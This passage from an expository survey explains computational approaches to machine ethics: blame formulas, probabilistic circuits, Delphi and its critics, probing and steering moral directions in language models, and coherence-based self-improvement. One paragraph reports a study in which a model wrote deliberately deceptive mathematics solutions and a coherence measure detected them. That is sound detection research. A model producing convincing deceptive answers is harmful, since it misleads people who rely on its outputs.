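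Adding participants' ratings of general statements, such as that protecting oneself should take priority over protecting others, gave the highest accuracy, 85.5 per cent. Sivill interprets these ratings as deontological beliefs, or beliefs about which acts are right or wrong in themselves, and takes the gain as evidence that people combine such beliefs with a concern for outcomes. A simpler explanation is that people's stated priorities help predict their choices, whatever kind of belief those priorities express.

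Sivill then applied the model to 20 more varied dilemmas, on subjects from coma patients to bear attacks. Designing features for these was much harder. Accuracy rose as Sivill added features, up to seven, and then fell. With eleven, the model did not converge. The method therefore worked on car crashes in large part because one short list of features describes them all.

### A degree of blame

A person's values do not determine how much blame they deserve when something goes wrong. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner (2018), in *Towards Formal Definitions of Blameworthiness, Intention, and Moral Responsibility*, define a degree of blameworthiness, from 0 to 1, for a particular outcome. It depends on how much the act raised the probability of the outcome and how costly an alternative would have been:

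blame = (P(outcome if act) − P(outcome if alternative)) × (N − extra cost of alternative) / N.

If the act did not raise the probability, the first term is zero. If the alternative would have cost no more than the act, the extra cost is zero. N must be greater than the cost of any available act. The larger N is, the less the extra cost reduces blame.

Suppose a carer leaves a frail patient alone, which raises the risk of a fatal fall from 0.2 to 0.9. Staying has a cost 4 units higher than leaving, and N is 10. The degree of blame relative to staying is 0.7 × 6/10 = 0.42. If N were 100, it would be 0.7 × 96/100, or about 0.67. The carer could instead have phoned a neighbour, which would have reduced the risk to 0.5 at a cost 1 unit higher than leaving. With N at 10, the degree of blame relative to phoning is 0.4 × 9/10 = 0.36. The overall degree of blame is the highest figure for any alternative,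 which here is 0.42.

The cost term explains why people do not usually blame Bob for failing to give up his own life to save Tom. The probabilities used to assign blame need not be the ones the person had in mind. A drunk driver may sincerely think an accident is unlikely, and a doctor may think a drug is safe because he was too lazy to read the warnings. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner would judge the doctor by the probabilities that someone who had read the warnings would assign.

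An act can have a high blame score without being wrong. In the trolley problem, a runaway trolley will kill five people unless someone diverts it to a side track, where it will kill one. On this definition, the person who diverts it is fully blameworthy for that one death, although most people think diverting it is reasonable. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner therefore define intention separately. Roughly, a person intends an outcome if they would not have acted had the act made no difference to it. Someone who diverts the trolley to save the five would have diverted it even if doing so had not affected the person on the side track, so they do not intend that death.

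Blame is also harder to assign in groups. If every fisherman expects the others to overfish, each can reasonably think that holding back would make almost no difference, so each receives a low blame score when the fish run out. But together the fishermen could have prevented the collapse, so the group is almost fully to blame. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner leave open how to divide the group's blame among its members.

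### Learning a circuit from decisions

The definition needs probabilities and utilities, and Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner do not explain where to get them. In *Deep Tractable Probabilistic Models for Moral Responsibility*, Hammond and Belle (2018) built a system that learns both from records of decisions. Each record uses yes/no variables to describe the context, the decision and, where available, the outcome.

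The system represents the probabilities of all possible combinations as a circuit, a network of branches that multiplies and adds numbers. Suppose people flip the trolley switch in 80 per cent of recorded cases, and the person on the side track dies in 60 per cent of the cases where they flip it and in none where they don't. A circuit with two branches gives the probability of that death as 0.8 × 0.6 + 0.2 × 0 = 0.48. Larger circuits nest many of these branches. Learning a circuit involves finding a useful arrangement of the branches and setting their probabilities to fit the records.

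Users can also supply logical constraints, for example that nobody can be on both tracks at once. The circuit then gives impossible combinations a probability of zero. In all three of Hammond and Belle's experiments, circuits with constraints were smaller than circuits without them and fitted unseen records better. The constraints in these experiments described what could happen, not what people ought to do, although Hammond and Belle compare constraints to moral rules such as a ban on killing.

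A circuit of this kind is called tractable because a basic probability can be computed from it in time proportional to its size. Calculating blame requires many such computations, since the system adds up results over combinations of contexts, decisions and outcomes. In the worst case, the number of combinations doubles with every extra variable, so ten more variables multiply the work by 1,024. In practice, constraints greatly reduce the number of combinations. In the trolley experiment, only 180 of the 8,388,608 combinations of 23 variables were possible.

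### What would have happened otherwise

Blame depends on what would have happened if the person had acted differently, and records show only what did happen. Suppose half of a hospital's patients have a severe form of a disease. Surgeons operate on 80 per cent of the severe cases and 20 per cent of the mild ones, with these death rates:

| | Severe cases | Mild cases | All recorded cases | If everyone had the same treatment |
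|---|---|---|---|---|
| Surgery | 40% | 10% | 34% | 25% |
| No surgery | 60% | 20% | 28% | 40% |

Surgery lowers the risk for both kinds of patient, but more people die after surgery than without it because surgeons operate mainly on severe cases. A system that used the recorded rates would blame surgeons for operating. The last column corrects this by working out the death rate for each kind of patient and averaging the rates according to how common each kind is:

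P(outcome if act) = Σ P(outcome | act, context) × P(context).

Hammond and Belle use this formula, which gives the right answer only if the recorded context includes everything that influences both the decision and the outcome. If the hospital did not record severity, the system could not make the correction, and more records of the same kind would not help.

Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner use "cost" to mean the burdens of an act, such as effort, danger or emotional upheaval. Hammond and Belle instead calculate cost from the expected utility of all the recorded outcomes, including what happens to other people. Their model can therefore assign less blame for not choosing an alternative if participants would have disliked that alternative, whatever their reason.

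### Cancer, teamwork and trolleys

Hammond and Belle's first experiment used 100,000 artificial records of decisions about lung cancer, generated from a published strategy for choosing tests and treatments. At every stage, the circuit gave the recommended decision the highest probability. The learned utilities were highest for successful surgery on patients whose cancer had not spread to the centre of the chest, and much lower for death. These results are a useful check that the software works, but the experiment could not test whether real doctors maximise expected utility, because the records came from a strategy that usually does.

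The second experiment used 7,446 records from a game in which more than 1,000 people allocated tasks to virtual workers and then reported how happy they were with the result. Hammond and Belle found no obvious relationship between a strategy's popularity and the happiness it led to, although one would be expected if people choose better acts more often. The learned utilities almost exactly matched how often each outcome occurred, and the best rating for quality received only the third-highest weight. Hammond and Belle suggest that players may have played too few rounds to learn which strategies worked, or that strategies made little difference to the results.

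For the third experiment, Hammond and Belle surveyed people about trolley problems with 30 combinations of victims, including strangers, a best friend, family and a pet. Participants could do nothing, flip the switch, push whoever was on the side track in front of the trolley, or sacrifice themselves. The survey produced 360 records, equivalent to 12 people answering every question. The circuit's most probable decision matched the majority's in all 30 combinations. The learned value of each character also closely matched how often that character survived. However, Hammond and Belle acknowledge that survival depended on the same choices the system had learned from.

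The blame scores moved in sensible directions, but some seem too high. In one case, 100 people are on the main track, and either five strangers or the participant's family are on the side track. When the probability that it is the family rises from 0.3 to 0.6, the blame for the family's deaths after flipping the switch rises from 0.264 to 0.554. Hammond and Belle told participants that the switch works 60 per cent of the time, so flipping it raises the probability of the family's deaths by only 0.3 × 0.6 = 0.18 at the lower probability and 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.36 at the higher one. Blame cannot exceed that increase, so these scores suggest that the system had learned inaccurate probabilities from its few records.

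The blame for doing nothing and letting the 100 people die falls from 0.153 to 0.110 as the family becomes more likely to be on the side track. It falls because participants valued their families highly, which increases the expected loss from flipping the switch. Many people would accept this as an excuse, but someone who thinks that 100 lives should outweigh family loyalty would not. The survey cannot settle this disagreement because it records only participants' preferences.

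### Is moral value a single number?

All these models put every consideration on one scale. That alone assumes little, because the numbers can just record which outcomes a person ranks above others. The stronger assumption is that considerations add up at fixed rates. If saving a person is worth 2 and saving a pet is worth 0.1, the models imply that a car should spare 21 pets instead of one person. Anyone who thinks that no number of pets could outweigh a person needs a different model, because changing the weights isn't enough.

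No set of fixed positive weights can fit the cases of the four patients used to train MedEthEx, and a probability model can hide this problem. A Perceptron would fail visibly, since it would keep making mistakes however long it trained. A model with a noisy choice rule would still return an estimate, but it would imply that the ethicists were more likely to reject at least one of their considered verdicts than to choose it. A verdict that looks like human error may instead follow from a principle that the model cannot express.

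Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues acknowledge that people may act as if they had several kinds of value that they cannot freely trade off against each other, and that the right weights can depend on a person's role. Parents may normally favour their own child, but a parent supervising a school trip owes the same care to every child. A modeller can add a feature for each such complication, but only after someone has noticed it.

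### Do choices reveal values?

The models also differ in how they relate choices to values. Suppose people choose one act 75 per cent of the time and another 25 per cent. Hammond and Belle assume that the probability of a decision is proportional to its expected utility, so the first act must be three times as good as the second. On Kim and colleagues' rule, the first act is better by ln 3, or about 1.1 units, and the ratio of the two values has no meaning. The same choices therefore lead to different values, and so to different conclusions about new cases.

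Consistency can also look like strength of feeling. In the Moral Machine model, a respondent who saves the child 88 per cent of the time has a weight of 2. The respondent may care a lot about children but sometimes click carelessly, or may care only slightly but answer very consistently. Only the product of the weight and the person's consistency affects the choices, so the choices alone are not enough to separate the two.

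Even consistent choices can fit several motives. *Inferring Hidden Motives* (Stanley, Zhang and Lewis, 2025) studies games in which one player chooses between two ways of paying both players. If the total is fixed, giving the other player more also reduces the gap between them, so generosity and a dislike of inequality lead to the same choice. Varying the total can separate the two motives. If the options are 3 units each, or 3 for the chooser and 5 for the other player, a generous chooser prefers the second option, while one who only dislikes inequality prefers the first.

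Stanley and colleagues used all 625 combinations of payments from 1 to 5 units and compared 526 possible utility functions. The best one had seven parameters. Most people gave a stranger's payment some positive weight, but gave their own about nine times as much. When participants predicted other players' choices, they expected people to mind being behind more than being ahead, but the choosers' decisions showed the opposite.

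These results support one part of the approach, since a model that used Bayes' rule to update its estimates matched people's predictions better than the models that didn't use it. They also show why estimated values are not yet moral weights. Few people would say that their own welfare matters morally nine times as much as a stranger's, but a system that inferred moral importance directly from choices would attribute that view to them.

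### Checking the estimates with people

One remedy is to ask people whether the estimates are right. *From Weights to Words* (2026) describes an experiment in which a system infers a person's preferences from choices between pairs of options and expresses them in words. A language model first finds the dimensions along which the options differ. In one version, the system then puts its three most important inferences into sentences, and the participant confirms or removes each one. Participants also judge summaries of their preferences and rate predictions of choices they have not yet made.

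Describing people's inferred values in words lets them reject an inference they would not see in a list of numbers. Someone who saved the adult because they misread the picture could say so, and the system would not have to count the choice as evidence of indifference to children. People may still confirm a description because it is flattering, so their agreement is better evidence of the values they would like to have than of the values they act on. The values they would like to have may be more useful for moral advice.

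Other researchers use Bayesian methods to estimate how much people disagree. *Beyond Human Judgment* (2025) analyses more than 250,000 annotations of the moral values expressed in over 100,000 texts, without assuming that each text has one certain label. It separates disagreement among people from uncertainty about how well language models perform. The language models did about as well as the best human annotators. They missed fewer moral values but identified slightly more that the annotators had not. A model that includes disagreement among annotators can show that people are divided about a case, which a single majority label would hide.

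## What language models learn about morality from text

A language model can work from an ordinary description of a case, whereas the probability models could use only features that someone had listed. Researchers have tested what language models learn about morality by checking their answers and, more recently, by examining the numbers inside them.

### Delphi

The best-known language model trained specifically on moral judgements is Delphi, which the Allen Institute for AI released in October 2021. *Can Machines Learn Morality?* (Jiang, Hwang and colleagues, 2021) describes the original system, and the journal version, *Investigating machine moral judgement through the Delphi experiment*, followed in 2025. A user types in a situation, and Delphi classifies it as good, bad or discretionary (a matter for the individual) and adds a short phrase. It returned "it's wrong" for killing a bear,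 "it's okay" for killing a bear to save a child, and "it's wrong" for killing a bear to please a child.

Delphi began as T5, a Google language model with 11 billion weights. Its developers started with a version that had extra training on common-sense questions before teaching it about morality, because moral judgements often depend on how the world works. For example, someone who doesn't know that electric sockets are dangerous can't see what is wrong with asking a child to touch one with a coin.

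Jiang and colleagues then trained Delphi on the Commonsense Norm Bank, which contains 1.7 million moral judgements about everyday situations. They assembled it from four existing datasets, whose annotators were mainly educated white Americans doing small online tasks for pay. Fewer than 1.7 million of the judgements are independent, because the researchers made several examples out of some of them. For instance, they used "it is kind to protect the feelings of others" to make a second statement, "it is rude to protect the feelings of others", which Delphi had to learn to disagree with.

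Crowdworkers judged 92.8 per cent of Delphi's answers to 1,000 unseen examples from the Norm Bank to be correct. The figure for GPT-3, a general language model that OpenAI released in 2020, was 60.2 per cent. In a separate comparison, Delphi reached 86.9 per cent accuracy after training on only one in every thousand of the Norm Bank's examples, and 93.2 per cent after training on all of them. Much of its ability therefore probably came from its earlier training on text and common sense.

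The researchers also wrote 259 situations that add context to simple acts. The added context always shifted Delphi's answers in the same direction as people's judgements, and the size of the shift also matched in 74.5 per cent of cases.

Delphi's errors often concerned particular groups of people. Jiang and colleagues combined 38 human rights with 213 identities to make 8,094 statements, such as "poor people have the right to own property". Delphi disagreed with 1.3 per cent of them overall, but with about 6 per cent of those about groups defined by wealth or class. Changing "have the right" to "should have the right" reduced the overall rate to 0.2 per cent. Some of the errors may therefore have come from judging whether people have these rights in practice, rather than whether they should.

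Other mistakes came from the annotators' limited experience, or from queries unlike anything in the training data. Delphi classed eating with the left hand in India as normal, though many people there find it offensive. Users of the public demonstration also got bad answers about "mass genocide for greater good". Jiang and colleagues reduced such errors with a hybrid system that combines Delphi's answers about a case and its parts with ten moral rules, then searches for the judgement that causes the fewest contradictions. The hybrid did 3.7 per cent better on morally charged trick queries and 2 per cent worse on the Norm Bank.

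### Predictions in the form of advice

Jiang and colleagues say that Delphi predicts moral judgements and does not prescribe a moral truth. They released the Norm Bank as a record of particular people's judgements, without endorsing those judgements. Their approach follows the philosopher John Rawls's 1951 proposal to collect many people's judgements about many cases and look for patterns. They argue that this lets researchers rely less on their own moral views than they would if they wrote the principles themselves.

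Zeerak Talat and colleagues rejected this description in *A Word on Machine Ethics* (2021), later published as *On the Machine Learning of Ethical Judgments from Natural Language* (2022). They call Delphi "an inconsistent model of normative ethics" because its answers tell people what is right. In Fitzgerald's summary, Delphi's output has the form "you should do your homework", but the data support only "these annotators think doing homework is good".

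Talat and colleagues also deny that ethics is a test a machine could pass. Societies form and revise their norms through debate and dissent, whereas a trained model preserves what some people thought at one time. An average of their judgements usually reflects the majority view or the status quo, and either may be wrong. It also makes no sense to hold a model responsible for its moral judgements, as we can with a person.

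Fraser, Kiritchenko and Balkır (2022), in *Does Moral Code Have a Moral Code?*, asked whose outlook Delphi had learned. They adapted several psychology questionnaires, including one based on Moral Foundations Theory. This theory, developed by Jonathan Haidt, Jesse Graham and others, holds that people's moral judgements rest on several distinct concerns, or "foundations", usually care, fairness, loyalty, authority and sanctity (which covers purity and degradation).

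Delphi's answers gave the most weight to care and fairness. They also supported treating everyone's welfare as equally important, but never supported harming someone for the greater good. This is roughly the outlook of young, liberal, highly educated Westerners, who provided most of the training judgements. We would expect this result if labels are mainly evidence of what the annotators think.

Delphi's answers were not always consistent. It disagreed that an action can never be wrong if it conforms to a society's traditions, but also disagreed that such an action may be wrong. It approved of diverting a runaway trolley to kill one person instead of five, despite rejecting every questionnaire item that justified harm for a greater good.

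Delphi also called 11 of 16 mere breaches of convention wrong, including putting ketchup on a Caesar salad. Fraser and colleagues take this to mean that Delphi cannot tell morality from personal taste. However, the developers had deliberately included social conventions in the Norm Bank because they doubt that a coherent line separates conventions from morality. Delphi may have learned to mix the two from these examples.

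Fraser and colleagues also object that even a flawless description of people's morality would not establish how a machine should act. In the Moral Machine experiment, which they cite as an example, most respondents preferred that a car hit overweight people rather than athletes, but hardly anyone would want to build that preference into a car.

Jiang and colleagues reply to such criticism that AI systems already make decisions with moral consequences, such as screening job applications, so giving them no moral training is not a neutral choice. They accept that people disagree and that future systems need judgements from more cultures, but cite research in law, anthropology and psychology that finds important similarities between moral systems. They also agree that principles are needed to correct people's shared prejudices, and that Delphi is not ready to guide anyone's decisions.

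This answers the charge that the researchers endorsed whatever their annotators believed, but it is less convincing when someone puts Delphi to use. Jiang and colleagues used it to pick the most morally positive sentences for computer-generated stories, and other researchers used it to keep agents in a text-based game from harmful acts. In both cases, what a machine did depended on a prediction of crowdworkers' judgments. Anyone who uses Delphi this way needs a reason to think those judgments are a good enough guide for the purpose. That is easy to defend for writing a friendly short story but much harder for judging a patient's refusal of treatment.

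### When a few words change the answer

A classifier can be highly accurate on unseen examples and still mislabel cases when a few important details change. Fitzgerald replicated the original classifier for Moral Stories, one of the datasets in the Norm Bank. The original was 99.8 per cent accurate, and the replica, which used a much smaller language model than Delphi's, scored 99.55 per cent on 2,000 original test cases. When Fitzgerald changed a few words in 188 cases so that the correct label also changed, accuracy fell to about 51 per cent. One edit replaced the cigarettes a child gave to classmates with candy cigarettes.

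The classifier may have responded to some of the edits rather than guessed, although its accuracy of 51 per cent looks like guessing. Its original answers were nearly all correct and every edit reversed the correct label, so it would have scored close to zero if it had ignored the edits. Instead, it changed its answer about half the time. It did worst when the edit changed only an object, as with the cigarettes, and got 6 of those 23 cases right.

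Other edits left the facts unchanged and added a misleading opinion, such as that someone "behaves morally" by shooting a man over a parking space. Accuracy on these cases was 77 per cent. Changing the characters' names or genders made no difference.

Fitzgerald wrote the edits, and both the sample and the model were small, so the exact figures may not hold for Delphi or for newer models. But the test shows how a classifier can be almost perfect on a dataset without learning the distinctions that people make. The original stories may contain wording patterns that usually go with the right label, and an edit can break a pattern while leaving the story easy for a person to judge.

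### From Delphi to general models

At first, general language models did worse than Delphi at its own task. Jiang and colleagues report that GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model of 2023, judged 79.5 per cent of Norm Bank examples correctly. The comparison favours Delphi, which had trained on judgements from the same annotators in the same format. Showing GPT-3 30 examples raised its accuracy from 60.2 to 82.8 per cent. Much of the original gap was therefore probably due to unfamiliarity with the kind of answer required.

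General models have nevertheless overtaken dedicated systems as moral advisers, because they can discuss a long case, take in new facts and explain an answer, while Delphi returns a phrase. *Tracing Moral Foundations in Large Language Models* (Yu, Yi and colleagues, 2026) cites research in which people rated language models' moral justifications and advice as comparable to or better than those of professional ethicists. These ratings measure how good the advice seems, and separate tests are needed to show whether the models respond to the right reasons.

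The shift to general models also makes it harder to find out where a moral answer comes from. Anyone can look through the Norm Bank to see what Delphi's annotators thought. A general model learns from an enormous amount of text, most of which has no moral labels. Researchers have therefore begun to look for moral information in the models' internal activity.

### Reading a direction inside a model

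A language model processes text in a series of layers, and at each layer it represents the text with lists of numbers called activations. As in Guarini's network, a list of 2,048 activations places the text at a point in a space with 2,048 dimensions. If the model represents care, texts about care should tend to lie further along some direction in this space than other texts.

A probe is a simple classifier that looks for such a direction. To train one for care, a researcher collects sentences about harm or kindness and similar sentences on neutral subjects, runs them through the language model, and records the activations. The language model itself does not change. The probe gives each activation a weight, much as a Perceptron does, and calculates

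score = w · h + b,

where h is the list of activations, w is the list of weights, b is a constant, and w · h means multiplying the matching numbers and adding the results. A positive score means "about care".

Suppose a model has only two activations, and the probe learns the weights 0.6 and 0.8 with a constant of −1.2. A sentence about bullying has activations of 2 and 1, so its score is 0.6 × 2 + 0.8 × 1 − 1.2 = 0.8. A sentence about parking has activations of 1 and 0, so its score is −0.6. The weights also define an arrow pointing 0.6 units across and 0.8 units up. Moving a point along this arrow raises its score more than moving it the same distance in any other direction, so the arrow is the probe's direction for care.

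Researchers compare two directions using the cosine of the angle between them. It is 1 if the arrows point the same way, 0 if they are at right angles, and −1 if they are opposite. For arrows of length 1, multiplying their matching numbers and adding the results gives the cosine. The care arrow and an arrow that goes 1 unit straight across have a cosine of 0.6 × 1 + 0.8 × 0 = 0.6. In a space with thousands of dimensions, two arrows chosen at random are almost always nearly at right angles to each other.

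A successful probe shows that the activations contain some information, but not that the model uses it when it answers. To test that, researchers can "steer" the model by adding a multiple of the direction to its activations as it runs, then checking whether its answers change.

### Five foundations in 14 models

Yu and colleagues looked for directions for the five moral foundations in 14 models with 7 to 70 billion weights. These were seven models from the Llama, Qwen and Mistral families, each in a "base" version trained only to predict text and a version trained further to follow instructions.

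They averaged the activations for about 200 short scenarios involving one foundation and subtracted the average for scenarios that merely break a social convention. The result is also an arrow in the space of activations, and they got it without training a probe. A language model wrote most of the scenarios in the style of a smaller set made by psychologists, and human experts checked them.

The researchers tested whether the directions matched people's understanding of the foundations by measuring how far Reddit posts lay along each direction. People had already labelled the posts by foundation, but the researchers gave the models only the text. In all seven base models, the posts for every foundation lay further along its direction, on the whole, than the comparison posts did.

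The match was real but modest. In a typical base model, between 56 per cent (for loyalty) and 61 per cent (for authority) of the time, a random post with a foundation's label lies further along the direction than a random comparison post. Chance would give 50 per cent. These figures come from the layer where each direction worked best. They support the claim that the models distinguish the foundations, but they are too low to show that a model's moral concepts have the same structure as people's.

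Since base models already had the directions, the researchers conclude that this structure comes from learning to predict text. Instruction training then made care much more distinct in one Llama model but made all five foundations less distinct in a Qwen model of similar size.

Steering gave the clearest results. Yu and colleagues asked each model to rate statements from a moral foundations questionnaire from 1 to 5, and calculated the average rating from the probability the model gave each number. They added a foundation's direction to the activations at various strengths. In 68 of the 70 combinations of model and foundation, ratings for that foundation rose roughly in proportion to the strength. Subtracting the direction lowered the ratings.

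This is good evidence that the directions affect what the models say about morality, although the researchers chose the layer for each test by how well steering worked there, which makes a clear result more likely. Steering also changed the models' answers about political views, in line with the link psychologists have found between conservatism and concern for loyalty, authority and sanctity.

Yu and colleagues also broke the directions into smaller parts with sparse autoencoders, networks that describe activations as combinations of a few features from a very large set. In one Llama model, some features related to care responded to physical suffering and others to emotional distress. Steering with ten such features at once usually changed the questionnaire answers more than steering with the whole direction.

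### Six directions with something in common

Reblitz-Richardson (2026), in *How Language Models Organize and Structure Moral Knowledge*, found that the directions for different moral foundations partly align. If they all pointed the same way, the model would have a single detector for moral content, and if they were at right angles, nothing would connect the foundations.

The study used three base models from the Allen Institute's OLMo family, the smallest with about 1.5 billion weights and the others with about 7 billion. It trained a probe for each of six moral foundations, the usual five plus liberty. Each probe learned from just 32 pairs of sentences written by a language model. One sentence in each pair had moral content, and the other was neutral but similar in length, structure and topic.

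High accuracy means little with so few examples. A probe on the smallest model has 2,049 numbers to learn from 64 sentences, and many directions would separate those sentences perfectly. Every probe classified all 16 of its test sentences correctly in at least one layer, but a probe with a true accuracy of 80 per cent could sometimes do that by luck. Reblitz-Richardson therefore checked the directions by retraining the probes on 200 random resamplings of the pairs. In the smallest model, the new directions were nearly always close to the original ones from the seventh layer onwards, with an average cosine similarity above 0.8.

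In those layers, the average cosine between the directions of two different foundations was about 0.26, which is an angle of about 75 degrees. The directions are clearly distinct but partly aligned. Reblitz-Richardson then trained six probes the same way for non-moral contrasts, such as past and present tense or formal and informal style. The average cosine between their directions was 0.013, so they were almost exactly at right angles.

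The difference shows that the shared part does not come simply from training six probes on small sets of sentences, but it is less clear that the shared part is moral. The foundations all belong to one subject, while tense and style have little to do with each other, so one would expect the foundations to have more in common. Probes for six kinds of sport might share a direction for the same reason. Moral sentences also tend to be emotional, and Reblitz-Richardson acknowledges that the study did not test whether emotion explains the result.

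The shared part appeared early in training. Before training, the smallest model had an average cosine of 0.06, and the probes did no better than chance. The cosine rose to 0.34 after 5,000 training steps, then fell to 0.29 over the next 31,000 as the foundations became slightly more distinct.

Reblitz-Richardson also calculated directions for the same foundations from 30 scenarios that psychologists had written and tested, and compared them with directions from the study's own sentences. For a given foundation, the cosine between the two was only 0.07 to 0.21. Two directions for care found with different examples can therefore be less similar than directions for care and fairness found with similar examples. Using only five scenarios for each foundation must have added a lot of noise, but it is still too early to speak of a single direction for care in a model.

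### Directions for dilemmas

Reblitz-Richardson also trained probes on dilemmas in which two foundations conflict. In one, a nurse gives a dying patient an unapproved painkiller because following protocol would mean hours of agony, so care conflicts with authority. Each of the 15 pairs of foundations had 20 dilemmas, and each dilemma had a matching neutral sentence.

If a model represented this conflict simply as care plus authority, the dilemma's arrow would lie in the plane that contains the care and authority arrows. For a dilemma arrow of length 1, the share that lies in the plane is the squared length of its projection, or shadow, on the plane. A shadow of length 0.5, for example, gives a share of 0.25.

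The average share was about 12 per cent, measured at the layer where it was highest for each pair. It was about 4 per cent for planes made from two foundations that were not in the dilemma, and would be about 0.1 per cent for random arrows. The foundations in a dilemma therefore contribute to its direction, and about equally, but most of the direction lies outside the plane they form.

Reblitz-Richardson suggests that the remaining 88 per cent represents the conflict itself, and that the model represents both moral claims before producing a judgement. Some of it probably comes from differences in writing style and from random error. The dilemmas read like short stories while the single-foundation sentences are plain statements, and Reblitz-Richardson found that this difference accounts for part of the separation between them. Each dilemma probe was also trained on only 16 pairs, and random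 error in a 2,048-dimensional space falls almost entirely outside any particular plane.

### Do the foundations form two groups?

Moral Foundations Theory predicts that the foundations form two clusters. Care and fairness, along with liberty where researchers include it, are "individualizing" foundations, which protect individuals. Loyalty, authority and sanctity are "binding" foundations, which hold groups together. Neither study of the models' activations found this division, but the two studies disagree about which foundations belong together.

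| | Yu and colleagues | Reblitz-Richardson |
|---|---|---|
| Models | 14, from three families | 3, from one family |
| Foundations | 5 | 6, including liberty |
| What they compared | how far apart differently labelled Reddit posts lie | angles between probe directions |
| Care and sanctity | each stands mostly apart | the most consistent pair |
| Loyalty and authority | nearly merge in every model | closest pair in one middle layer |

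The two sets of results partly agree. In the middle layer for which Reblitz-Richardson gives all the cosines, loyalty and authority are the most similar pair, at 0.33. Fairness is also slightly closer to authority (0.29) than to care (0.26), and Yu and colleagues found the same order in 12 of their 14 models. The results conflict most clearly over care and sanctity. Reblitz-Richardson placed them in the same cluster in 10 of 16 layers and suggests that both concern protecting something vulnerable, while Yu and colleagues found sanctity isolated in 12 of 14 models. The studies used different models, texts and measures, so it is hard to say which difference explains the conflict.

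Reblitz-Richardson's failure to find the predicted groups is weak evidence against them, because the test could not have reached statistical significance. There are only ten ways to divide six foundations into two groups of three, so even if the predicted division had fitted the data best, the probability of that happening by chance would have been one in ten, above the usual limit of one in twenty. However, the predicted division never ranked higher than fourth of the ten in the smallest model.

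The missing groups may not be a fault in the models either, since Yu and colleagues point out that the division is also unstable in surveys across cultures. They suggest that fairness, loyalty and authority may lie close together in language models because training rewards compliance.

Yu and colleagues think the separate directions support moral pluralism, the view that morality involves several basic concerns, over the view that morality is only about harm. But they sorted the scenarios by foundation before looking for the directions, so the categories came from the theory. When Reblitz-Richardson had an algorithm group the activations of moral sentences without any labels, the groups hardly matched the foundations, scoring at most 0.03 on a measure where 1 is a perfect match. A model can therefore contain enough information to distinguish care from loyalty without organising moral text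 by foundation.

### Recognising harm and judging it

None of these directions represents wrongness. The probes learned to separate sentences with moral content from neutral ones, and Yu and colleagues' averages separated one kind of moral concern from breaches of convention. Neither method compared wrongful harm with justified harm, so a text can lie far along the care direction just because it is about someone getting hurt.

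One report about the patient who refuses antibiotics on religious grounds might say that the carer accepted the refusal and the patient died, and another that the carer treated the patient by force and the patient lived. Both reports concern harm and the patient's liberty, so good probes for care and liberty should detect both in each report. The MedEthEx ethicists would approve of only the first carer, but the probes would not show this, because they detect which concerns a case raises and not which one should prevail.

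Steering a model by strengthening its care direction makes it give higher ratings to statements about care, whether or not care deserves more weight in the case at hand. If the model already gave care too much weight, steering it further toward care would make its answers worse.

A probe for verdicts would need pairs of cases that raise the same concerns and use similar words but call for different verdicts, such as killing a bear to save a child and killing one to please a child. It would also need to succeed on cases about other concerns, such as broken promises, to show that it had found more than a feature of stories about bears. Fraser and colleagues describe what may be the nearest existing result. In earlier language models, Schramowski and colleagues (2022) found a "moral direction" that agreed well with people's ratings of what is socially acceptable to do.

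Even a perfect probe of this kind would be trained on people's labels. Without correct answers from another source, a researcher could not tell whether the direction it found represented "this is wrong" or only "people call this wrong".

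## Filling gaps by coherence

Every set of moral labels has gaps and errors, and nobody has an independent list of correct answers to fix them with. Coherence might fix some of them instead. If moral truths support one another, a model could infer missing verdicts from the ones it has and reject labels that conflict with the rest.

In 2024 Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, gave a similar reason for thinking that language models can learn an accurate picture of the world from flawed text. He suggested that true statements belong to a "relatively simple web of truth" that lies do not fit into. Queloz (2025), in *Can AI Rely on the Systematicity of Truth?*, argues that ethics probably lacks such a web, at least in part, which would make it harder for models to go beyond their training data on ethical questions.

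### How one truth leads to another

Statements are consistent if they do not contradict each other. They are coherent, in Queloz's sense, if they also support each other, so that someone who knows some of them can infer others. "Paris is in France" and "copper conducts electricity" are consistent, but neither is a reason to believe the other.

Queloz borrows an illustration from the philosopher Nicholas Rescher. A noughts-and-crosses grid contains a single X, in the left-hand square of the middle row. All these statements about it are true:

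1. There is exactly one X.
2. The X is not in the top row.
3. The X is not in the bottom row.
4. The X is not in the middle column.
5. The X is not in the right-hand column.
6. The X is not on a diagonal.
7. The X is not in the right-hand square of the middle row.

Someone who lost statement 5 could recover it. Statements 1, 2 and 3 put the X in the middle row, and statement 7 rules out that row's square in the right-hand column.

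The same links can expose a mistake. If a witness reports that the X is in the centre, the report contradicts statements 4 and 6, so anyone who trusts those statements should reject it. But the links can also spread a mistake, because someone who trusts the witness more would have to give up two true statements.

### Coherence in mathematics

Language models can improve some of their answers in this way. *Self-Improvement as Coherence Optimization* (Qiu, Ismail and colleagues, 2026) measures the coherence of a set of answers by the probability a model assigns to the whole set, taking each answer in light of the others. The procedure repeatedly picks a question and has the model answer it again while showing it the other questions and their current answers.

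The researchers tried the procedure on a small Llama model with sets of 100 school mathematics problems. Average accuracy rose from 25 to 36 per cent over 40 rounds, although nobody gave the model any correct answers. On problems not used in the procedure, it rose from roughly 30 to 40 per cent. Some early runs became stuck on answers that were coherent but poor, so they kept mixing in the model's original way of answering.

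Another experiment is directly relevant to Amodei's remark about lies. The researchers had GPT-5 write honest solutions to groups of related mathematics problems, along with solutions meant to be wrong but convincing. A much weaker model assigned higher probability to the deceptive solutions when it scored each one separately. However, the honest solutions' probabilities rose more when they appeared together, so a measure of coherence could detect deception that the weaker model's separate scores had missed.

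The method depends heavily on the probabilities the model has already learned. Qiu and colleagues illustrate this with sauces. Suppose 30 per cent of people put mayonnaise on both burgers and fries, and nobody puts it on only one of them. Mustard is more popular than mayonnaise on burgers, at 35 per cent, and ketchup is more popular than mayonnaise on fries, but only 17.5 per cent of people put mustard on burgers and ketchup on fries. The most coherent pair of answers is therefore mayonnaise on both.

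For moral questions, a model's expectations come largely from what people have written. In the books of a slave-owning society, "slavery is permissible" and "runaways must be returned" would strongly support each other. Qiu and colleagues prove an accuracy guarantee that is strongest when the model's expectations are close to the process that generates the correct answers, but nobody knows how close they are in ethics.

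### Why values may not fit together

Queloz's doubts about ethics come from value pluralism. Pluralists think there are several basic values, such as honesty and kindness, that do not reduce to a single value such as well-being. These values are often incompatible. If a friend asks for your opinion of their bad novel, there may be no answer that is both fully honest and fully kind. The values are also often incommensurable, meaning that no common unit measures them and no general rule ranks one above the other. Pluralists conclude that truths about values need not form a coherent system.

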